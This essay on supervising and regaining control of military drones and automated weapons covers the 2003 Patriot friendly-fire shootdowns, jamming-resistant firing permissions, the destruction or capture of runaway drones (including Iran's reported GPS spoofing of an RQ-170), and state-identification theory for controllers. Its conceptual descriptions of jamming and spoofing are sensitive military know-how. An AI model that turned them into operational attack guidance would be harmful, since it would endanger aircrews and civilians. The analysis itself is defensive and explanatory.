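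An operator supervising several drones must also choose which one to look at. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections by fleets of up to 15 drones. The pilots wore a headset that showed the drones flying over a miniature 3D model of the site, and they could take manual control of one drone at a time while the others continued automatically. The researchers tested the pilots' awareness with a standard technique, asking them during the task what was going on around them. The pilots kept a good grasp of the mission with five to ten drones, but with more, they stopped following the whole fleet and mostly reacted to alerts.

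This exploratory study was designed to measure awareness rather than takeover speed, and six people are too few to establish a limit. The simulated site was also stable and well planned, with no enemy jamming the links, so the numbers may be optimistic for a war. One finding from the design process probably applies more widely. An early version of the display automatically zoomed in on and followed whichever drone the pilot selected. This made it quicker to take over that drone, but pilots said they lost track of the rest of the mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced it with a gentler zoom.

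One person can supervise a much larger group of machines if the machines are more autonomous. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies from OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which one person could supervise 100 air and ground robots, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. The paper recommends that the person set the mission and its limits, authorise important actions and handle exceptions.

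Exceptions that need an operator tend to occur together. A common way to estimate how many drones one person can manage is to divide the time a drone can work without attention by the time it takes to attend to it. If each drone can run for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the estimate is ten. This assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If a jammer disrupts all ten at once, the last one waits four and a half minutes while the operator deals with the other nine.

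### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aviators. A Patriot battery combines a radar, computers and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. People had the formal authority to prevent both of the 2003 launches, but they had very little information for deciding whether to do so.

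Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery's crew. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry into the accident.

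They had no good way to check the classification. Their equipment sent the Tornado a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, most likely because of a power failure the Tornado's crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Without it, the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

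US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Central Command blamed the Tornado's failure to identify itself. The British board listed that failure as one factor, along with the computer's overly broad criteria for recognising a missile, the crew's training and isolation, and the routing of aircraft. The British list is more useful for preventing another accident, because a better transponder would have saved this Tornado but would still have left the next crew to face a wrong classification with one minute and no second source of information.

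Commanders wanted a second look before any further launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of how that arrangement failed on 2 April. A battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

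Hawley describes the order differently. He writes that the officer at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. Hawley led the Army's later work on the alertness of Patriot crews, so he was well placed to know. But he had also been warning against automatic mode since 1992, and the accident supported his case. The public summary of the official report does not explain how the operators came to mistake a plane for a missile. Hawley attributes the false track to radio interference between radars. If he is right, the same interference may have affected both batteries, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than it seemed.

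Friendly aircraft also vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine engagements of Iraqi missiles. Two mistaken engagements amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, but they were two of the 11 engagements by Patriot crews, or 18%. A system can make very few mistakes per flight and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing.

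The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system. That will help only if they have the skill to use it. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic had decayed because 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles. Hawley reports that the Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but did not make their training much longer. In his view, putting a poorly trained crew in charge of an automated weapon makes it fully automatic in practice.

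### Taking permissions away quickly and giving them back slowly

If a person has only a minute to judge an attack, the rules that decide when the software may attack matter a lot. In 2026 Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposed a rule for weapons that lose and then regain good information. In his example, a munition is circling over an area where its commander has approved attacks. Jamming cuts its link and corrupts its navigation, and its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then one clean position update arrives. If the software restores permission as easily as it withdrew it, a moment of good reception can rearm the weapon, and an enemy who switches a jammer on and off can influence when it attacks.

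Oktenli proposes making a weapon's permission to act harder to regain than to lose, so that it does not switch on and off repeatedly when the evidence is borderline. A thermostat avoids a similar problem by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Designers would first specify what evidence each action needs, requiring more for attacking than for navigating. Permission would lapse as soon as the evidence failed. It would return only after good evidence had lasted for some time, an independent source had confirmed it, or an operator had given fresh approval. Each permission would apply only to the evidence that justified it, so a change of target track or software version before firing would cancel it. Testers would then try to make the weapon recover its permissions too early, for example with pulses of jamming.

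One objection is that an enemy could jam continuously and be safe from attack. Oktenli replies that letting the weapon keep full permission to attack when its evidence is bad does not defeat the jamming, and only makes the weapon act on uncertain information. He would let the weapon continue to navigate, track and report, and still attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agreed.

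This works well for the munition in Oktenli's example, which can usually circle a little longer with little harm. But an enemy can exploit slow restoration. If the rule requires 30 seconds of unbroken good evidence, a jammer that transmits for one second in every 30 can keep the weapon disarmed indefinitely. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming takes fewer resources than continuous jamming and is harder to locate. A rule that required 25 good seconds out of the last 30 would force the enemy to jam about six times as much, though it would also accept some corrupted evidence. Oktenli offers no test results that would help to choose between such rules.

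The objection is much stronger for defensive weapons. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 10 kilometres in 33 seconds, so a 30-second wait would leave a defender three seconds to respond. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule, but does not propose one.

The aftermath of the Patriot shootdowns shows how dangerous it can be to withdraw firing authority from every unit. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in April 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley writes that the order took the units "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain approval.

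A narrower rule could keep automatic fire for tracks that no aircraft could produce, such as a steep descent at several times the speed of sound, and require a second source for everything else. That would probably have spared the Tornado, but not necessarily the F/A-18, because in Hawley's account the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Catching that error would have required a separate sensor to check the track within seconds, and the Defense Science Board found that the communications needed to share and compare tracks were "simply not there".

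## Stopping or destroying a platform that no longer obeys

If the crew cannot restore control and no flight termination system ends the flight, somebody has to decide whether to let the platform run out of fuel or stop it from outside by jamming, seizing, disabling or destroying it.

### Comparing the options

Letting a drone fly on gives the crew hours to try to restore the link, but nobody chooses where it comes down, and the owner may never find it. A US Predator lost its link on 4 September 2017, and U.S. Air Force investigators still had no wreck when they finished. They concluded only that the crew could not restore the link "for unknown reasons". Another Predator vanished in May 2009 after its crew stopped receiving its data, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).

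Jamming works within seconds if a jammer is in range, but only against a platform that needs the signal. Jamming the control link can cut off an intruder who is sending orders, but it has no effect on a drone that already ignores that link. Jamming satellite navigation signals may only make such a drone drift further off course.

Seizing a drone means sending it commands it will accept, or false navigation signals that steer it somewhere safe. This saves the aircraft and the evidence, but it requires a working receiver and a method prepared in advance. Commands also need valid keys.

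A drone that has been disabled, for instance by a hit to its engine, can stay mostly intact and may glide a long way. If it is at 6,000 metres and glides 15 metres forward for each metre it loses, it could come down anywhere within 90 kilometres. If a missile instead breaks it up at that height while it is flying at 80 metres per second, the heavy pieces fall for about 35 seconds and land within roughly 3 kilometres. Destroying a drone can therefore be safer for people on the ground than disabling it, if the shooter chooses the location well and hits the drone, which the crews at Palmdale failed to do.

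| Option | Time needed | Danger to people below | Risk of capture | Evidence lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let it run out of fuel | Often hours | Nobody controls the crash site | High near enemy territory | Little, if the owner finds the wreck |
| Jam it | Seconds, if a jammer is in range | Depends on its stored response | Depends on where it then goes | Little, unless it crashes |
| Seize it | Minutes, if the method is ready | Low if it can land | Low | Very little |
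| Disable it | However long an interceptor takes | A long, uncertain glide | Moderate to high | Some |
| Destroy it | However long an interceptor takes | Debris, stray shots and live weapons | Low for the whole aircraft, higher for parts | Often most of it |

The decision often depends on how much time is left. A drone flying at 80 metres per second toward a border 150 kilometres away will cross it in 31 minutes. If a fighter needs 20 minutes to take off and catch up, the crew can wait at most 11 minutes before sending for it. They should probably send for it at once, because the pilot can still hold fire after reaching the drone.

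### Recognising a returning drone

Anyone about to shoot at an aircraft needs to know whose it is. A base normally recognises its own drone because the drone answers a coded radio query, reports its position, or arrives when and where the crew expects it. A drone flying home after losing its link may be recognisable only by when and where it arrives, and an attacker can imitate that by arriving at the same time.

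On 28 January 2024 an attack drone struck Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported a preliminary account from two anonymous US officials. They said the attack drone had flown in low while a US drone was returning, and that nobody tried to shoot it down, possibly because the defenders confused the two.

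The Army's later investigation supports a different explanation. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the investigators' report of more than 4,500 pages, though the Army had withheld over half of it. At 5:30 a.m., the watch crew were following a US drone that had finished its flight. A minute later, their radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew and the base's powerful camera stayed on the friendly drone, and nobody assessed the object as a threat. The explosion came about four minutes after the radar contact. The crew told investigators they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or thought too far away to matter.

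On these findings, the returning drone distracted the crew, but they did not mistake the attacker for it. A better coded radio query would help a crew that confuses two aircraft, but not one that never examines the second contact. Counting the expected drones might have helped here. If a base expects one drone and the crew can already see it land, any other track needs an explanation. This rule is tiring to follow when the radar cannot tell drones from other objects, as at Tower 22, and investigators also blamed the night crew's "cumulative exhaustion". The Army has since cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight.

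The crew might not have been able to stop the drone even if they had recognised it. Tower 22 had only electronic defences against drones, and four months earlier Army Central, the regional command, had refused its request for a system that could shoot them down. But the crew could have ordered everyone to take cover without knowing whose drone it was. That order should require much weaker evidence than an order to fire, because a false alarm disrupts people's sleep, while firing by mistake may destroy a friendly drone returning to base.

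### The Reaper shot down over Afghanistan

On 13 September 2009 a US crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's official account, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone was on course to leave the country, so a crewed Air Force aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote northern area. The drone hit a mountainside, and there were no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

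*F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) gives a fuller account, retelling a New York Times report based on military documents that WikiLeaks had published. The controllers tried repeatedly to regain control as the Reaper approached Tajikistan. As a last resort, commanders sent an F-15E fighter, whose missile took out the drone's engine. The controller regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the drone into the mountain. If this account is right, the fighter only disabled the Reaper, and the drone's own controller destroyed it.

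The leaked documents should be read with some caution. *The Afghanistan War, WikiLeaked* (Shachtman, 2010) describes a log of a gunfight in Helmand that left out the Marine sniper team who had started it. Logs with such gaps can still be good evidence that a missile hit the drone and that the link came back, but they are poor evidence of why the link failed. The Air Force did not know the cause at the time, and a spokesman quoted in Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* declined to speculate before an investigation.

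The motive is also partly inferred. The Air Force confirmed that the drone was about to leave Afghan airspace but did not say what it feared would happen next. An armed aircraft crossing a border uninvited is reason enough to act. Commanders may also have worried about the drone's secrets. Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) points out that operators can order a Reaper to wipe its data, but that this might not work once the link is dead.

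### The S-70 destroyed over Ukraine

The Russian air force faced a similar choice on 5 October 2024, but over Ukrainian-held territory. Its S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth drone, came down near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine* (Tirpak, 2024) reports that a Russian fighter chased the drone and shot it down, and that the Ukrainians had the wreckage.

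This was not clear at first. That day, a local official said that Ukrainian forces had shot down a Russian bomber, according to ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*. Photographs showed the wreck on a house that had caught fire. The Independent describes video of a jet flying briefly alongside the drone before the shot. Many reports identified the jet as an Su-57, but Jennings notes in *Ukraine conflict* that the video does not confirm the type.

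Why the Russians fired is less certain. The usual explanation is that a malfunction cut the drone's contact with its operator and it strayed toward Ukrainian territory. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims of advanced drone* repeats a claim from the website Defence Blog that radio intercepts caught panicking ground commanders, who reportedly told the fighter pilot to try diverting the drone with his wing before they settled on a missile. Loss of control is plausible, since a pilot would hardly fly alongside his own side's drone and shoot it down if it were obeying, but no official Russian account confirms it. The drone was probably armed, as the EurAsian Times' *Russia’s 1st “Stealth” Aircraft Shot Down* reports the remains of a guided glide bomb at the crash site.

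If the Russians meant to keep the drone out of Ukrainian hands, they only partly succeeded. Because of the missile, Ukraine did not get an intact aircraft, but the pieces fell about 16 kilometres behind the front line on the Ukrainian side. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence found Western-made components in them, according to Ukrinform's *Western components found in Russia's latest Okhotnik drone*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine finds US, German, Swiss parts in Russian new stealth drone Okhotnik* lists Analog Devices, Texas Instruments and Infineon among the manufacturers. These findings help sanctions enforcement, but they do not explain why the drone stopped obeying, if it did. To keep the wreckage from Ukraine too, the pilot would have had to fire several minutes earlier, when there was more reason to hope that the link would return.

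### The RQ-170 that Iran captured

In December 2011 Iran obtained an almost complete American stealth drone, an RQ-170 Sentinel that the CIA was using for reconnaissance. It came down near Kashmar in north-eastern Iran. Iranian officials said a cyberwarfare unit had taken it over and landed it with little damage.

An Iranian engineer later gave The Christian Science Monitor a more detailed version. He said the Iranians jammed the drone's satellite and ground links, which made it fall back on its autopilot. By his account, they then sent false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its computer calculated that it was at its home base in Afghanistan.

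US officials said that operators had lost control of the drone over western Afghanistan. One senior official said there was no sign that hostile fire had brought it down, which leaves open the possibility of jamming. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, said later that there had been "a problem with the aircraft" and that it had landed where it wasn't supposed to.

The drone's condition is the main public evidence, and it supports neither side strongly. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, argued that the airframe was too intact for an engine or navigation failure, and that the cause was therefore an electronic attack or a glitch in the command system. But some US officials said that the drone had broken into three pieces and that the Iranians had reassembled and painted it for display. A drone can also survive an engine failure in fairly good shape if it glides down,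 although it would need some luck to do so with nobody steering.

American engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors rather than GPS. That makes the Iranian story harder to believe but does not refute it, because designers often use satellite signals to correct the drift of inertial sensors, and false signals could enter through those corrections. Whether this would work depends on how much weight the RQ-170's software gives GPS when the two disagree, which is not public.

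A third possibility, between the two accounts, is that the Iranians jammed the link without then taking control of the drone, and the drone's stored response failed. A log of the positions the drone computed, together with a recording of the signals it received, could distinguish these explanations, but neither is public. In 2013 Iran released video that it said came from the drone, apparently showing a landing at Kandahar. If the video is genuine, Iran extracted data from the aircraft, but this doesn't establish how Iran got it.

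President Obama asked for the drone back, and Iran refused. Former vice president Dick Cheney said that Obama should have immediately ordered an air strike to destroy it. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone whose design, according to Israeli media, was largely based on the RQ-170, the model Iran had captured. A strike might have prevented Iran from copying the design, but it would have risked a much larger conflict. It was unlikely to deprive the US of evidence, because Iran already had the wreck.

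### Secrecy against evidence

An owner loses more evidence by destroying a platform when its own people can reach the wreck. On 31 August 2025, a Reaper's engine stopped over the Middle East, 19 hours into the drone's first flight since a routine engine change. The crew, in South Dakota, had not lost control. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, which investigators signed in August 2026, records that the control surfaces responded to every command until the end. Two automatic and two manual attempts to restart the engine failed. The crew steered away from populated areas toward what looked like flat desert and lost the link only in the last 2,000 feet. The landing gear collapsed on impact, with weapons still on board.

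US forces then removed the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest. The only reason the board gives is "the circumstances and the location of its landing". *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) notes that US forces commonly bomb disabled aircraft to keep them from an enemy. That is the likely motive here, but the Air Force has not confirmed it.

The investigators had no parts to examine, so they worked from the data logs, which showed that the engine had lost its fuel supply. The manufacturer, General Atomics, reproduced the recorded change in fuel flow in a laboratory by suddenly closing a shutoff valve. The company also knew of other fuel control units in which a wire had rubbed against the casing, and in an earlier test, a wire in such a unit had shorted and sparked. The board concluded that a chafed wire had probably sent a stray voltage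 to the valve. The laboratory test is good evidence that the valve closed but much weaker evidence that a wire closed it, a question that opening the unit might have settled.

Another Reaper had crashed in Africa on 29 November 2023, less than a minute after take-off, and its wreck was also unavailable. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on that crash, the manufacturer listed six possible causes and ruled out four. The remaining two were a loss of air pressure in a line to the fuel control unit and a failed motor inside it, and the board could not choose between them. The Air Force lost the two Reapers, together worth $45 million, within two years, and blamed the same component for both losses without being able to examine it.

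Investigators can sometimes establish why an aircraft crashed even after its wreckage has been destroyed. After a Predator crashed in Afghanistan on 4 September 2009, friendly ground forces destroyed the wreckage, but investigators still traced the crash to a faulty propeller servo (Air Combat Command, 2010).

The officer who orders a demolition has to worry about an enemy reaching the wreck that night, but if the cause of the failure remains unknown, whoever flies the same model next month is at risk. A recovery team therefore needs two lists, one of secret parts and one of parts that could explain the failure. A fuel control unit, for example, may hold no secrets but still be the most useful part to recover. If the team cannot carry a part away, they can at least photograph it and record its serial number before they set the charges.

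The second list matters most after a real loss of control. The 2025 crew had a working link until shortly before impact, and the investigators had good logs. When the link fails, the ground station stops receiving data just as the fault begins, so the only record of what the drone did next may be on board. A team with ten minutes at such a wreck should take the flight computer and the radio receiver first, unless something else on board is so secret that losing it would be worse than losing another drone to the same fault.

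## Working out or resetting the state of an unknown machine

A crew may have a working link to a platform, or have the platform on a workbench, and still not know its state. For example, the platform may answer every command without showing whether its weapon is armed. The mathematician Edward Moore founded the theory of this problem in 1956 with "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines" (*Gedanken* is German for "thought"). Moore considered an observer who cannot open the machine and can only try to infer its state by sending inputs and seeing the outputs.

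Moore's machines have a finite number of states, and a transition table lists the output and next state for every combination of state and input. *Homing and Synchronizing Sequences* (Sandberg, 2005) surveys the work that followed Moore's paper. Researchers now distinguish three kinds of test. The outputs from a distinguishing sequence reveal the machine's initial state, and those from a homing sequence reveal its final state. A synchronising sequence brings the machine to the same final state whatever state it started in, so nobody has to read its outputs. It is therefore the only one of the three that a crew can use when they can still send commands to the platform but no longer receive its reports.

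### A controller with three states

A hypothetical weapon controller has three states. In Safe, the weapon is disarmed. In Hold, it is paused but still armed. In Search, it is looking for a target.

| State | "Status" | "Resume" | "Make safe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Replies "idle", stays in Safe | Replies "done", stays in Safe | Replies "done", stays in Safe |
| Hold | Replies "idle", stays in Hold | Replies "done", goes to Search | Replies "done", goes to Safe |
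| Search | Replies "searching", stays in Search | Replies "done", stays in Search | Replies "done", goes to Safe |

A status query identifies Search at once but returns "idle" for both Safe and Hold. The only way to tell those two apart is to send "resume" and query again. The sequence status, resume, status is a distinguishing sequence. A controller that began in Safe replies "idle" to both queries, one that began in Hold replies "idle" and then "searching", and one that began in Search replies "searching" both times. But if the controller was in Hold, sending "resume" starts an armed search.

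Leaving out the first query gives a homing sequence, which is resume followed by status. The reply "idle" means that the controller is now in Safe, and "searching" means that it is now in Search. If the reply is "searching", nobody can tell whether the controller was already searching before the test or the test made it start.

"Make safe" is a synchronising sequence of one command, because it puts the controller in the same state whatever state it was in before. A crew worried about an attack should send it, but afterwards the controller's state won't show what the earlier one was. Investigators would want to know if it was Hold, because that would mean the weapon had stayed armed while it appeared idle. If the crew can spare a second, they should send a status query first. The query changes nothing on board, and a reply of "searching" would narrow down which state the controller was in.

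The crew also cannot confirm from the replies that "make safe" worked. If a fault left the controller in Hold, a status query would still return "idle", and only "resume" would expose the failure. A designer can avoid these problems with a small change, making the status reply for Hold "idle, armed" so that one harmless query distinguishes all three states.

### Why the present can be easier to establish than the past

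An operator cannot always determine which state a machine started in by sending it commands, however well chosen. Yannakakis (2006) notes that this is true even of minimal machines, in which any two states produce different outputs for at least one sequence of commands.

Testing a machine to find its current state can make it impossible to work out which state it started in. Consider a machine with three states and two buttons. Pressing red gives "yes" from states 1 and 2 and leaves the machine in state 1, while from state 3 it gives "no" and the machine stays there. Pressing blue gives "yes" from state 1 and the machine stays there, while from states 2 and 3 it gives "no" and leaves the machine in state 3. Either button therefore shows which state the machine is in after the press. But if the first press is red and gives "yes", the machine could have started in state 1 or 2, and further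 presses cannot settle it. The same is true of states 2 and 3 if the first press is blue and gives "no".

Two copies of the machine in the same state would solve the problem, because the observer could press red on one and blue on the other. A sister aircraft would not work, because it was not in the same state when the fault occurred. A copy of the original's memory might work, which is one reason to copy a recovered machine's memory before testing it.

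### How long the tests can be

The table gives the main results for a minimal machine with *n* states. The results for homing and synchronising sequences come from Sandberg's chapter, and those for distinguishing sequences from Yannakakis and from Lee and Yannakakis (1994), in *Testing finite-state machines*.

| Sequence | Does one always exist? | Inputs needed in the worst case | Deciding whether one exists |
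| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinguishing, fixed in advance | No | Exponential in *n* | Very hard (PSPACE-complete) |
| Distinguishing, chosen step by step | No | On the order of *n*² | Fast |
| Homing | Yes | *n*(*n*−1)/2 | Not needed |
| Synchronising | No | Between (*n*−1)² and (*n*³−*n*)/6, as of 2005 | Fast |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and researchers doubt that any fast method for them exists. An observer who wants to identify the machine's starting state therefore gains a great deal by reading each output before choosing the next input.

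The limit on the length of a homing sequence follows from a procedure. The observer keeps a list of the states the machine could be in now, picks two of them, and sends inputs to which they would give different outputs. The reply rules out at least one state, so after at most *n*−1 rounds only one remains. While all *n* states are on the list, a single input is enough to separate some pair, because if no single input could separate any two states, no longer sequence could either. With *n*−1 states left, the observer may need two inputs to separate a pair, and so on up to *n*−1 inputs for the last pair. The total is at most 1 + 2 + … + (*n*−1), or *n*(*n*−1)/2.

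Moore proved this limit for an observer who chooses inputs step by step. According to Sandberg, Hibbard showed in 1961 that the limit also holds for inputs fixed in advance, and that for every *n* some machine needs the full number of inputs. Those machines need just as many inputs when the observer chooses step by step.

Testing a controller with 100 states takes at most 4,950 inputs, which is practical. But 20 bits of memory can hold about a million states, and testing those could take up to about 550 billion inputs, or 17 years at a thousand inputs a second. A flight computer has billions of bits. Engineers can use these tests to establish which mode a controller is in, but not to recover everything in its memory.

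Treating the parts of a platform separately can shorten the homing sequence. *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (2026) includes a proof that a homing sequence for one machine followed by a homing sequence for another is a homing sequence for the two together. An autopilot with 20 modes and a weapon controller with 10 have 200 combined states, for which the general limit is 19,900 inputs. Two separate sequences need at most 190 + 45 = 235. This works only if both parts receive every command, the crew see both sets of replies, and neither part affects the other. If the weapon disarms itself whenever the autopilot turns for home, for example, the combined sequence may fail.

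Synchronising sequences are less dependable, because some machines have none. If a single "toggle" command switches a weapon between armed and disarmed, a crew who don't know its starting state and cannot see its replies can never be sure of disarming it, because each toggle only swaps the two states. With a separate "disarm" command, they need only one message. In general, a synchronising sequence exists exactly when, for every pair of states, some sequence of inputs takes both to the same state. Sandberg's example is a factory robot that has to pick up parts lying at unknown angles. Walls push each part from a planned series of directions until it lies at a known angle, without the need for a camera.

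Ján Černý found machines with *n* states that need (*n*−1)² inputs to reset, and conjectured in 1964 that no resettable machine needs more. For 100 states, his conjectured limit is 9,801 inputs, while the best limit proved when Sandberg wrote was 166,650.

A computer can quickly find a homing or synchronising sequence that works, but finding the shortest one is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as machines grow. A crew can let a computer search for days before launch, but once a drone is out of control they would have to accept a longer sequence than necessary.

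Crews usually know something about the starting state, for instance that the drone has already taken off. Any sequence that works from every state will still work for them. If no such sequence exists, there may still be one that works from the few states they consider possible, but deciding whether there is one is PSPACE-complete, and the sequence may be extremely long. Sandberg illustrates this with an example from Lee and Yannakakis. Suppose a machine is at the start of one of six loops, with prime lengths of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 steps, and the crew do not know which. A "finish" command works only at the end of a lap and locks the machine permanently at any other time. The machine has fewer than 50 states, but the crew must advance it 30,030 steps before they can safely send the command.

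### When the transition table is wrong

All these methods assume that the observer has the correct transition table for the machine. Suppose a software update changed the three-state controller so that "resume" also sends Safe into Search. A crew with the old table queries a controller in Safe and gets "idle", then sends "resume", queries again, and gets "searching". The crew concludes that the weapon was armed from the start, when it was in Safe until their own command started the search.

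Working out an unknown table is much harder than finding the state of a machine whose table is available. A machine with only three states, three inputs and two possible outputs has nine table entries, each with six possible values, so about 10 million tables are possible. Without a limit on the number of states, no finite test is enough, because the next input might always be the first to trigger a hidden behaviour. If an intruder added a function that responds only to one 64-bit code, ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it.

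Even if the table is right, the crew have to allow for two possible next states when jamming or a bad radio link may have blocked a command. Sandberg notes that deciding whether a synchronising sequence exists is PSPACE-complete for machines with several possible next states, and that no algorithm can solve the problem in general when chance determines the next state. Numbered acknowledgements avoid much of this difficulty because they show the crew which commands arrived.

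Real controllers also have timers. If Hold changes to Safe after a minute without commands, waiting is an input. Replies can also arrive late, and a crew may match one to the wrong command. *Studying homing and synchronizing sequences for Timed Finite State Machines* (2025) extends both kinds of sequence to machines with delayed outputs and examines which classes of these machines the usual methods still apply to.

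### Position, velocity and observability

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so no table can list all their values. Engineers use equations instead, and call a system observable if its outputs over time determine its state. For linear systems, in which each quantity in the next state is a weighted sum of the present quantities, they can check this with a test that Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960.

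Suppose a drone moves in a straight line at constant speed, and its state *x* consists of its position and velocity. Each second its position changes by its velocity, so *x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*), with *A* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The sensor reading is *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*), where *C* depends on what the sensor measures. To apply the test, engineers stack the rows *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on, one for each quantity in the state, and find the rank of the resulting matrix, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a combination of the others. The system is observable if the rank equals the number of quantities in the state, which is two here.

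If the sensor measures only velocity, *C* = [0, 1] and *CA* = [0, 1]. The rows are identical, so the rank is 1 and we cannot recover the position. A drone that reports 15 metres per second for an hour could have started anywhere. If the sensor measures position, *C* = [1, 0] and *CA* = [1, 1], so the rank is 2. Readings of 500 metres and then 515 metres show that the drone started at 500 metres and is moving at 15 metres per second.

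The same test shows why an operator cannot detect some kinds of spoofing from the drone's own position reports. If the state includes a third quantity, a constant false shift in the satellite position, the sensor measures position plus shift. Then *C* = [1, 0, 1], and the next two rows are [1, 1, 1] and [1, 2, 1]. The third row is twice the second minus the first, so the rank is 2 out of 3. The operator can still work out the drone's velocity, but cannot separate its true position from the shift, however many reports arrive. A radar that measures true position adds the row [1, 0, 0] and raises the rank to 3.

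In a linear system, sending commands does not help tell states apart either. A known command changes the outputs by the same amount whatever the starting state, so two states that give the same outputs without the command also give the same outputs with it. In the three-state controller, by contrast, "resume" affected Safe and Hold differently.

Full rank also does not guarantee accuracy. If each position reading can be wrong by 5 metres, a velocity calculated from two readings one second apart can be wrong by 10 metres per second. Taking the readings ten seconds apart reduces that error to 1 metre per second, provided the velocity was constant. Gusts and unrecorded steering commands violate that assumption and can make the estimate wrong, as a wrong entry in a transition table can.

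### Restarting faster than the vehicle can get into trouble

If operators suspect that an intruder has altered a machine's software, they can replace it with a clean copy and may not need to work out the machine's state. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes doing this repeatedly, whether or not anyone has detected an attack. The method relies on the fact that an intruder can take over a computer almost instantly but needs time to drive a vehicle from a safe condition into a dangerous one.

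After each restart, the vehicle's computer loads its software from memory that nobody can alter while the system is running. It keeps its network and debugging connections off so that no intruder can get in. A simple safety controller steers the vehicle while another program calculates how long the vehicle could safely remain under an intruder's control. The computer sends this time to a separate hardware timer, which accepts only one setting per restart. The computer turns its connections back on and hands over to the normal controller only after the timer is set. When the time runs out, the timer restarts the computer, and no software on the computer can prevent the restart.

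The calculation has to ensure that, whatever an intruder does, the vehicle stays within its safe limits until the next restart is complete and is then in a state from which the safety controller can keep it within those limits. To find such states, Abdi and colleagues approximate the vehicle by linear equations and choose a matrix *P* for which *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* is the vehicle's state, always falls while the safety controller is in charge. If this value starts below 1, it stays below 1, and they choose *P* so that every state with a value below 1 is within the safe limits.

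Suppose a drone is hovering at 90 metres, a restart takes one second, and the worst an intruder can do is stop the motors. Take gravity as 10 metres per second squared, ignore air resistance, and assume that the safety controller can slow a fall at the same rate. If the intruder has two seconds before the timer forces a restart, the drone falls for three seconds in total. It loses 45 metres and reaches 30 metres per second. The safety controller needs the remaining 45 metres to stop the fall, so two seconds is the longest safe interval. At 1,000 metres the longest safe interval is nine seconds. At 10 metres or lower there is no safe interval, so the safety controller has to fly the drone higher before it lets the normal controller take over. An intruder who could also fly the drone downward under power would shorten all these intervals.

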